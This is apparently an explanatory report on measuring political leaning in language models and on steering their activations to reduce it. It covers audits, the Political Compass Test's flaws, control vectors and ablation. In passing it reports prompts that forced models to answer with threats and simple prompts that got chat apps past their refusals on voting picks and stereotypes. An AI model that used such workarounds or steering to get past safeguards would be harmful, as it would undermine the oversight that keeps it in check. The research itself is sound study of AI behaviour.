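# Representation engineering and activation steering as tools for reducing political leaning in language models

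## What is political leaning in a language model, and how is it measured?

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing the internal state of a language model. Researchers look for patterns in the model's internal numbers that represent concepts, such as honesty or anger, and then alter those numbers while the model writes. Doing this without retraining the model is called activation steering. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether it can reduce a left or right tilt in a model's answers.

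To judge an attempt to reduce a model's political leaning, we need some idea of what can be adjusted inside the model and what would count as less leaning. The second is much harder to work out than the first.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

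In each round the model first looks up every token in a table, which gives it a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer does two jobs. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens (this is how "bank" comes to mean something different after "river"), and a feed-forward step then transforms the result for each token separately. A layer does not replace the list that it receives. It computes an update and adds it. If *h* is the list on arrival at layer *l* and *u* is the update, then

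*h*(*l* + 1) = *h*(*l*) + *u*(*l*).

This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. The model computes new activations for each text using the same weights, which are numbers set during training.

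An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space along which some concept varies. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the activation's position along the direction. For example, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. If left-wing texts reliably gave low values and right-wing texts high ones, the direction would be a candidate for "left against right". Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can also add a multiple of the direction to it, which moves the activation along that direction. However, a model may not have such a direction for politics, and moving along it may not have the intended effect.

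### Three things that neutrality could mean

In this report, political leaning means a systematic tilt of a model's answers toward one political side, on some stated measure. The definition refers to a stated measure because different measures give different results for the same model.

Many papers use the term "political bias" instead. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, point out that political scientists avoid that term because bias here means deviation from neutrality, and nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to measure deviations from it. They prefer to describe the pattern of positions that a model expresses, much as one describes a legislator by her votes, without making claims about inner beliefs. They also warn that the pattern depends on the prompt, so a model has several leanings rather than one.

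People who want to reduce political leaning in a model need a target, and in practice they aim at one of three. The first is the midpoint of a scale, where the model's positions average out halfway between left and right. The second is equal treatment, where two users who make mirrored requests from opposite sides get help of the same quality. The third is withholding an opinion, where the model explains the dispute without taking a side. Governments have also begun to write their own neutrality standards.

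A model can easily meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should go up, and a model answers, "Yes, but modestly, and phased in over five years." On a scale from abolishing the minimum wage to doubling it, this answer is near the middle. It meets the midpoint standard but fails the withholding standard, because it recommends a policy. Now suppose two users ask the same model for speeches, one for the increase and one against it, and the model writes both with equal force. It has treated the two sides equally, though neither speech is near the midpoint. If it had written a full speech for one user and three weak bullet points for the other, it would have failed on equal treatment without stating an opinion of its own.

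Another problem with the midpoint is that someone has to choose the scale. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) counted how often search engines and chatbots mentioned each political family before the 2024 European elections. The expected count could give every party equal attention, or attention in proportion to its past votes, polling or press coverage. None of these baselines is obviously right, so the paper compared its counts with several of them.

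A model's average can also sit at the midpoint because strong leanings on different topics cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues put 43 models on the same scale as American politicians and voters by asking the models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, rule on Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national election survey. The models looked moderate overall, but many did not on individual topics. A single model could land to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. A method that only moves a model's average to zero could leave these leanings in place.

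### The Political Compass Test and its critics

The most popular instrument in this field is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. To test a model, a researcher prompts it with each proposition and the four options, then enters its choices into the scoring formula.

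Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, asked whether this procedure measures anything stable. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. They therefore first gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four options without an instruction to choose. Four of the ten never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a small open model called Mistral 7B, failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95% contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% set out arguments for both sides. These answers are good by the withholding standard, but the Political Compass Test cannot score them.

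The next prompts again pressed the models to choose, with varying force. In the strongest, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. Compliance varied widely across models. The GPT-4 models rarely complied, the Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers once the prompts included threats, and Mistral 7B always gave a valid answer.

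The wording of the prompt also affected the results. With two of the more compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, Röttger and colleagues reworded only the opening question, in ten equivalent ways. Asking how Mistral "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. A similar change moved GPT-3.5 from −1.5 to −3.2. Shifts of this size exceed the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's own website placed them in 2020. The researchers then replaced the multiple-choice format with requests for texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces, while still telling the models to take a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and none changed in the other direction.

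*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the Political Compass Test, citing earlier work by David Rozado that found models leaning in the same direction on many different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own paraphrase experiment gives this some support, since both models stayed in the libertarian left quadrant under all ten wordings. The side a model leans toward therefore seems fairly stable, although its distance from the centre changes with the wording.

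A steering experiment needs to measure how far a model's score moves. If adjusting a model's activations moves its economic score two points toward the centre, that change is about as large as the one a synonym produced in Mistral. The models tested are now old and small, and newer ones may well give more consistent scores. But anyone relying on the test should show this by running it with several wordings before and after the intervention.

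### Stance classifiers, paired prompts and model judges

Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models on tasks that people actually give them, checking whether each result holds when the wording changes, and claiming no more than the tested setting supports. Researchers designing later measures have mostly followed the first recommendation.

Free-text answers can be labelled by a person or by a stance classifier, which takes a passage and a proposition and assigns a label such as "agree", "disagree" or "neither". Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as the classifier in their open-ended experiment, and it matched human labels on at least 99% of a 200-answer sample. Some steering experiments count partisan keywords instead, which is cheaper but much cruder. *IssueBench* (2025), by a team that again included Röttger, scaled up the stance-classification approach. It drew 212 political issues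 and 3,916 writing-task templates from real conversations between users and chatbots, and framed each issue in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways, for a total of 2,490,576 prompts. It measures issue bias, defined as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on a particular issue. *IssueBench* adds that some issue bias is fine, since one would want a model to be consistent on some questions.

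Two companies published evaluations of their own late in 2025, and they chose different targets.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from a charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On border policy, the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". A model judge, which is a language model with a written marking scheme, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. The scheme penalises five faults:

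- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without having been asked to
- refusing to engage without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. Charged liberal prompts produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes nonpolitical responses such as recipes and code, so the figure is not the rate of bias in political answers.

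Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) puts equal treatment first. Its method is paired prompts: send the model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, then compare the answers. The company used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics, in tasks that ranged from persuasive essays to jokes. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated whether both requests got help of similar depth and quality, and also recorded refusals and any mention of opposing views. (Other paired tests compare the sentiment or the helpfulness of the two answers.)

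| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The first four are too close to rank. The gap between them and GPT-5 also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, while GPT-5 ran without one. Claude's prompt asks for balance on politics, and Anthropic notes that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

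In both evaluations, a company used its own model to grade its own models. To check how much this mattered, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades with GPT-5's on a subsample of pairs. The two models agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This suggests the grading is consistent, but both models could miss the same bias. They can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they disagreed most about Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the answers was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as fair treatment depends on how neutrality is defined.

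Researchers can also ask the public whether models seem slanted. Andrew Hall and two coauthors did this and found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Perceived slant may differ from measured slant, and a company that worries about trust may care more about how users perceive its model. Anthropic writes in its post, "There is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

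### The audits of 2026

Researchers used elections in Sweden and the United States as an occasion to try the newer methods on current models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, adapted the *IssueBench* design to Swedish. The researchers took 107 issues, most from the online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties, and combined them with 77 writing tasks and three framings. Six models (versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok) wrote a total of 148,302 texts. A seventh model sorted each text into one of six classes, from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con", plus refusals. For each issue, the researchers averaged a model's neutrally framed texts into a position between −2 and +2 and compared it with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

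GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of the proposition on 50, but that alone doesn't show a political lean, since some propositions come from the left and others from the right. The clearer evidence is that Grok's text was more conservative than the other five models' on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the others −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the others +0.83.

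The party comparison showed much less. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, but no difference between parties remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking is also hard to interpret because the study codes every party at 1 or 2 points from zero on every issue. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue, so its average distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's views, between 1 and 2. The actual distances, 1.45 to 1.92, fall within that range. A party with milder positions could therefore look closest to a model that agreed with no party. The classifier had also not been fully checked against human readers.

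The Swedish researchers sent every prompt to a model with no history. Real users have histories, as Bruinsma acknowledges in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), and ChatGPT can draw on them. In the last four days before the American midterms, a Princeton team tested whether this affects its answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats show how much answers vary when the memory setting stays the same. Two language models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), without being told which answers had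 used memory.

Memory changed the slant of answers only slightly. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. These figures are preliminary, and a few answers changed much more than the average. One Michigan Democrat got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. Even a small effect of this kind complicates attempts to correct leaning by changing a model's internal activations, because its direction depends on the user's party. Pushing every answer to the right would offset the effect for Democrats but make it worse for Republicans.

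ChatGPT almost never told the Princeton participants how to vote. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. On 21 October, ten days before the Princeton audit began, a research group called Convovo had obtained hundreds of recommendations by querying the underlying models through the interface for software developers instead of the chat apps. It asked each model to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of 479 races. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, says that GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers in which it named a major-party candidate, while Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Each model also refused several hundred times, and the headline percentages exclude those refusals. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that the chat apps declined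 to answer the same question, but that Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, told reporters that simple prompts could get round this and that the apps' picks then largely matched the earlier ones.

So the same family of products almost always withholds a political opinion in one audit and almost always favors one party in another. Both results can be right, because the chat app withholds an opinion while the model behind it has a preference that appears when it is pressed to answer. A forced choice between two candidates cannot show how strong that preference is, because a model with a slight but consistent preference for one party would name that party's candidate nearly every time, as would a model with a strong one.

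## How does representation engineering build and apply a control vector?

A control vector is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation, that software adds to a model's residual stream while the model generates text. To reduce political leaning, a researcher finds a direction that separates left from right inside the model, then chooses how to move activations along it. Both steps take little more than averaging and subtraction. The choice of how to move activations needs the most care, because a rule that seems to remove a leaning can push the model to the other side.

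### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built control vectors from as few as two words. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones. It then multiplies the difference by a number, the steering strength α, and adds the result at the same layer when the model reads a user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

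Subtracting a model's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love" takes very little computation because it requires no training. But the two words also differ in spelling and in the kinds of text they appear in, and the subtraction keeps every difference that the activations encode. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky) note in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activation addition does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. The obvious remedy is to use many pairs, so that the accidental differences average out.

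### What the model reads

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this family of methods and gave a fuller procedure, which they called linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning. They start from a whole concept and look for how the model represents it across thousands of numbers at once. They contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by tracing its individual neurons and the connections between them.

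Representation engineering starts with texts that should make the concept show up in the model's activations. For a concept such as happiness, the researcher puts each text into a template that asks the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". The activation at the last token is useful to read because the model is about to give its estimate. When Zou and colleagues fed in the scenarios without the template, the resulting direction was much less accurate.

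For a behavior such as honesty, the template contains an instruction instead. The model reads each true statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researcher records an activation at each token of the statement.

Instructions like these are easy to adapt to politics. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, an early and popular tutorial on vgel.me, used prompts that told Mistral 7B to pretend to be a very left-wing or a very right-wing person, followed by the openings of plain factual statements. With the resulting vector added, the model was asked who it was and described itself as an exploiter within the capitalist system. With the vector subtracted, it described itself as a "Chinese-American rookie" who always followed the rules. One exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests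 that a vector built from a label like "right-wing" can also carry associations unrelated to policy.

Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of texts that were much more similar. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which showed the target behaviour, and appended either "(A" or "(B" as the answer. The two texts in a pair are identical except for one letter, and the researchers record the activation at that letter. The letter itself also affects the activation, so averaging over pairs isolates the behaviour only if the answer showing it is A about as often as B.

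### From activations to a direction

Suppose each activation in a toy model is a list of three numbers. A left-wing and a right-wing statement about taxes give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A left-wing and a right-wing statement about immigration give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2). The first number depends on both topic and side, while the third depends only on topic.

The simplest way to get a direction from these is a difference of means. With *n* left-wing activations *a* and *m* right-wing activations *b*, it is

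*d* = (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)/*n* − (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₘ)/*m*.

The left-wing mean is (3, 1, 1) and the right-wing mean is (1, 1, 1), so their difference is *d* = (2, 0, 0). Dividing *d* by its length gives *v* = (1, 0, 0), a direction of length one. An activation's position along *v* is its first number. Left-wing activations average 3 and right-wing activations average 1, so the midpoint is 2.

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They subtracted the activations within each pair, scaled every difference to the same length and applied the technique to the differences. The subtraction cancels the topic. In the toy example, applying the technique to the four raw activations instead gives a direction of about (1, 0, 0.62), which mixes topic with politics because topic accounts for much of the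 variation.

Principal component analysis, however, usually subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. Here both differences are (2, 0, 0), so nothing would remain. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference, which leaves (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) after scaling. The analysis then gives the correct axis but not which end is left-leaning, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine that. They call the result a reading vector, and between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough to compute it.

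With so few examples, the method sometimes fails. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of samples gives much worse results because the texts happen to share a superficial feature, which the analysis picks up instead of the concept. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction that represents a model's default persona, recommends contrasting two sets of activations instead of using the main component of variation, which may mean something different in each model. Both approaches are still in use. *VISPA* (2026) applies principal component analysis to paired differences to find directions for human values, while *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a widely used estimator.

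A linear probe takes another route. It is a classifier that computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is an activation, *w* · *h* is the sum of the products of their numbers, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for left-wing texts and close to 0 for right-wing ones. The weight vector *w* then serves as the direction.

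The direction that best separates two groups may not be a good one to steer along. On the four statements, a probe would classify better than the difference of means. One left-wing and one right-wing statement both have a first number of 2, so *v* gives them the same score. A probe with weights proportional to (1, 0, −1) subtracts the topic, giving both left-wing statements a score of 2 and both right-wing statements a score of 0. But steering along (1, 0, −1) also changes the third number, which has nothing to do with politics.

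Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this on real models by steering the attention step, which consists of many parallel units called heads, each with its own small activation. They trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the setting they chose for LLaMA-7B. To each head's activation they added α × σ × θ, where α sets the strength, θ is the direction, and σ is the standard deviation of activations along that direction. Including σ keeps the push in proportion to how much each head's activations normally vary.

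Li and colleagues tried both the probe's weights and the difference of means as the steering direction θ. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, LLaMA-7B got 30.5% unsteered and 31.2% with a random direction. The probe's weights raised this to 34.8% and the difference of means to 42.3%, each at its own best strength. They therefore used probes to choose where to intervene and the difference of means to set the direction. This combination raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

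A theoretical argument also supports using means. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the smallest change, in the least-squares sense, that stops a linear classifier from distinguishing two groups' activations when only one group's activations can be changed. That change adds the difference of means to every activation in that group. The proof assumes that the software has been told which group each text belongs to. A control vector is ordinarily applied without that information, so it shifts the activations for every text.

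### Testing a direction

A direction that predicts a concept in a model may have no effect on its behavior, so Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of test. In a correlation test, researchers check whether positions along the direction predict the concept in new texts. In a manipulation test, they add or subtract the direction to see whether the output changes. In a termination test, they remove the direction to see whether the model gets worse at the task. In a recovery test, they remove the concept completely, then put the direction back to see whether performance returns.

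They ran the first three tests on utility, roughly how pleasant a scenario is, in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. Logistic regression, a linear probe, predicted utility best, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed the model's text. A single "Love" minus "Hate" pair predicted and steered well, but removing its direction caused no noticeable loss, so the model evidently did not depend on it. The difference of means did best across the three tests, and principal component analysis also did well.

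This evidence covers one concept in one model from 2023. Still, it is a reason for caution about any paper that reports only that a probe can tell left-wing from right-wing text, because even a very accurate probe may be useless for steering.

### Three ways to control a model

Zou and colleagues then compared ways of using what they had found. A reading vector requires the least computation, because the researcher calculates it once and adds the same vector to the activations for every input.

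A contrast vector is different for each input. The model processes the user's question under two opposite instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The software then takes the difference between the two sets of activations and adds a multiple of it to the activations in the normal run. When it steers several layers, it starts with the earliest and recomputes the difference for each one, because a change in one layer alters all the later ones. The method takes more than three times the usual computation.

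Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains a model to behave as if it were being steered, with no extra computation per answer. The researcher attaches small extra weight matrices to the model's attention layers and trains them to bring the model's activations close to a target, *h* + α*c*, where *h* is the original activation and *c* is the contrast vector. Because LoRRA changes the weights, it is not, strictly speaking, activation steering.

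The main honesty experiment used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which counts an answer as correct if the model gives the true option the highest probability. The figures are the percentages of correct answers for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
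| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Asking the model to be truthful did not help. The contrast vector added 17 to 18 points, which brought the larger model close to GPT-4, while the fixed reading vector added only 3 to 7. Results from contrast vectors are therefore weak evidence of what a fixed vector can do, though fixed vectors are much easier to deploy.

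The experiment establishes that the push made true options more probable relative to false ones. Zou and colleagues interpret this improvement as greater honesty, on the grounds that the models represented the truth but gave false answers anyway. The scores alone don't establish this, because a model can assign a high probability to a popular misconception just because it is common in the training text.

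### The bias experiment

The same paper includes a precursor to the political experiments. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat usually declined questions that touched on stereotypes, but adding "Answer as succinctly as possible" could make it give a stereotyped answer. Training had apparently made the model avoid the subject without removing the association. The election audits of 2026 found a similar gap between chat apps and the models behind them.

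Researchers collected a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements about race and extracted a bias vector from them. They then subtracted this vector while the model wrote descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Steering reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned a woman from 97% to 55%, and the share that mentioned a Black woman from 60% to 13%. As the researchers increased the steering strength, mentions of women and men settled at about half each.

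The vector came only from statements about race, but it also changed the model's assumptions about gender. In one example, it stopped the model from linking "she" with "nurse". Zou and colleagues conclude that the model has a unified representation of bias. That may be right, but a vector that makes the model more careful about people in general would produce the same results.

The choice of target matters here as well. An even split between women and men is a midpoint, which may differ from the actual share of patients that an accurate description would follow. The experiment shows that steering can greatly reduce an association, but the figures alone are not enough to judge whether the final proportions are right.

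### Adding, ablating and setting

Once there is a direction *v* of length one, the basic operation is addition:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

To apply the formula, the researcher has to choose a layer, a strength α and the token positions at which to add the vector. Turner and colleagues added their vector at selected positions in the prompt and found the middle layers most effective. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the user's prompt. Their best layer was the 13th in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually the 14th or 15th in the 13-billion-parameter version. If α is too large, the text breaks down into repetition.

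How well adding the vector works also depends on the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours and measured the probability that the larger model gave to the answer matching each one. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from humans, the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering hardly affected sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Adding the vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. Some of the sycophancy questions concerned users' political views, so this is a small early sign that political behaviour may be harder to steer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) still uses the same method, and studies how far the steering strength can be increased before a model's abilities suffer.

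Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

Ablating *v*, the direction that represents left against right, would not make the toy model neutral, although it seems the natural way to remove political leaning. The first number averages 3 for left-wing statements and 1 for right-wing ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which is farther right than the average right-wing statement, so every answer would have the political position of a right-wing hardliner.

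Addition has a different problem, which is that it shifts every activation by the same amount, including balanced ones. With α = −1, the average left-wing activation moves from 3 to the midpoint at 2, but an activation already at the midpoint moves to 1, where the average right-wing statement lies. If most of a model's answers lean left, this shift would improve its average score but make its balanced answers lean right. If a model's left and right leanings on different topics cancel out, no single shift could correct them all.

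There is a third operation, which sets the position to a chosen value *c*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *cv*.

With *c* = 2, every activation ends at the midpoint, wherever it started.

| Position along *v* | Before | Add −1 | Ablate | Set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average left-wing statement | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer at the midpoint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average right-wing statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

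Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) work out the general form in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, pointing out that ablation assumes, without justification, that a position of zero means the concept is absent. In real models, activations tend to lie far from zero, and most behaviours are usually present to some degree. Their formula replaces an activation's component along the direction with that of a reference point, then adds α times the full difference of means. With the right-wing mean as the reference, α = 0 puts every activation at 1, α = 1 puts it at 3, and α = ½ puts it at the midpoint. The strength α therefore sets an activation's final position, not just how far it moves as in plain addition.

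Setting moves activations to the same position whatever the user asks for. A user who requests a left-wing campaign speech has good reason to want activations on the left, but setting would move those too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses gentler rules. A cap lowers an activation's position only if it exceeds a threshold, and a floor raises it only if it falls below one. In the toy model, a cap at 2.5 and a floor at 1.5 would pull in the extremes and leave positions near the centre unchanged, but they would still weaken the campaign speech.

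### Mean-centring

These difficulties arise because activations share a large offset from zero, which appears in all kinds of text and isn't specific to any concept. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, dealt with this offset when building control vectors from a single set of texts, without an opposing set to subtract.

Suppose that a researcher has only the two right-wing statements, and uses their mean, (1, 1, 1), as a control vector to push the model to the right. Added to an activation at the midpoint, (2, 1, 1), it gives (3, 2, 2). The position along *v* has risen from 2 to 3, so the model has moved left. The vector consists mostly of the shared offset, which swamps the political part. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation over a broad sample of text:

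*f* = mean(target texts) − mean(broad sample).

If the broad sample is all four statements, its mean is (2, 1, 1) and *f* = (−1, 0, 0), which points to the right as intended.

Jorgensen and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-2 XL. They built vectors from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories and looked up which tokens each vector most resembled. Without centring, the list was the same for all three, headed by "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science-fiction list included "interstellar". They also steered GPT-J to carry out six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at the best layer but did not help at every layer.

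The same correction repairs ablation if we subtract the overall mean, remove the direction, and then add the mean back. Every activation then ends at the mean's position along *v*, which is 2 in the toy model, so centred ablation is the same as setting with *c* = 2. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, extends this by also accounting for how the numbers in an activation vary together. Applied to the four statements, it moves each left-wing one down by 1 and each right-wing one up by 1. Both tax statements end at (1, 1, 0) and both immigration statements at (3, 1, 2). A linear classifier can no longer separate left from right, but the first number still differs between the topics, a difference that plain setting would have removed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE as its main tool for erasing a concept.

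Centring is only as good as the sample used to compute the mean. If three-quarters of the statements had come from the left, with the same mix of topics, the overall mean would be 2.5 instead of 2, and centred ablation would leave every answer somewhat to the left of the midpoint. A real collection of political text has no obviously correct proportion of left to right, so whoever assembles it also decides, perhaps unintentionally, where the centre is.

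## Do models represent left and right as directions?

The toy activations in the last section were built to have a left-right direction, but a real model might not have one. Kim, Evans and Schein first looked for one using politicians, because political scientists have already scored every member of the US Congress from left to right.

### Placing 552 politicians on a line

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, took legislators' scores from DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure based only on recorded votes. It gives each legislator a point in a two-dimensional space and adjusts the points until they reproduce the voting record as well as possible, so members who usually vote together end up close to each other. The researchers used only the first dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).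 The second captures other divisions, such as regional ones.

Their list of 552 names covered everyone who served in the 116th Congress, from 2019 to 2021, plus the president. For each name, they asked a model to generate a statement by that politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". At that point, before the model had written anything, they recorded the activation of every attention head. They did this with three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 Chat, Mistral and Vicuna), each with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads.

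Each head then got its own linear probe. Since the label here is a score and not a category, the researchers used ridge regression, which picks the weights *w* that minimise

Σ(*y* − *w* · *x*)² + λ|*w*|²,

where *y* is a politician's DW-NOMINATE score, *x* is the head's activation and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe with more than a hundred weights can easily fit accidental patterns in a few hundred politicians. Kim and colleagues trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Their measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the politicians in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

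The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures slightly, to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Many heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8, so the information is spread widely through the model.

With 1,024 heads to choose from, some will seem to predict the scores well by chance. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians and retrained the probes. The best head then reached only about 0.15. They also replaced each score *y* with sin(10*y*), which goes up and down about three times across the scale, and the best heads reached about 0.55. So the probes cannot fit just any pattern imposed on the list of politicians.

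Kim and colleagues also tested whether the representation was linear. If a model stored ideology along a curve, a nonlinear probe should predict it better than a linear one. They trained small neural networks on the same activations, and the best of them matched the linear probe in Llama 2 (0.855), did slightly worse in Mistral (0.838) and did slightly better in Vicuna (0.872). They also cubed the politicians' ideology scores, which keeps the politicians in the same order but changes the distances between them. Rank correlation hardly changed, as expected, but the share of variance that the best probes explained fell from about 83% to about 61%, so the activations fit the original spacing much better than the distorted one.

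### Party, name or ideology?

A high correlation still leaves open what the probes have picked up. The obvious candidate is party, because Democrats and Republicans in recent Congresses barely overlap on this scale. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that a probe separates them perfectly. Its rank correlation over the whole Congress is then

0.75 + 0.25*r*,

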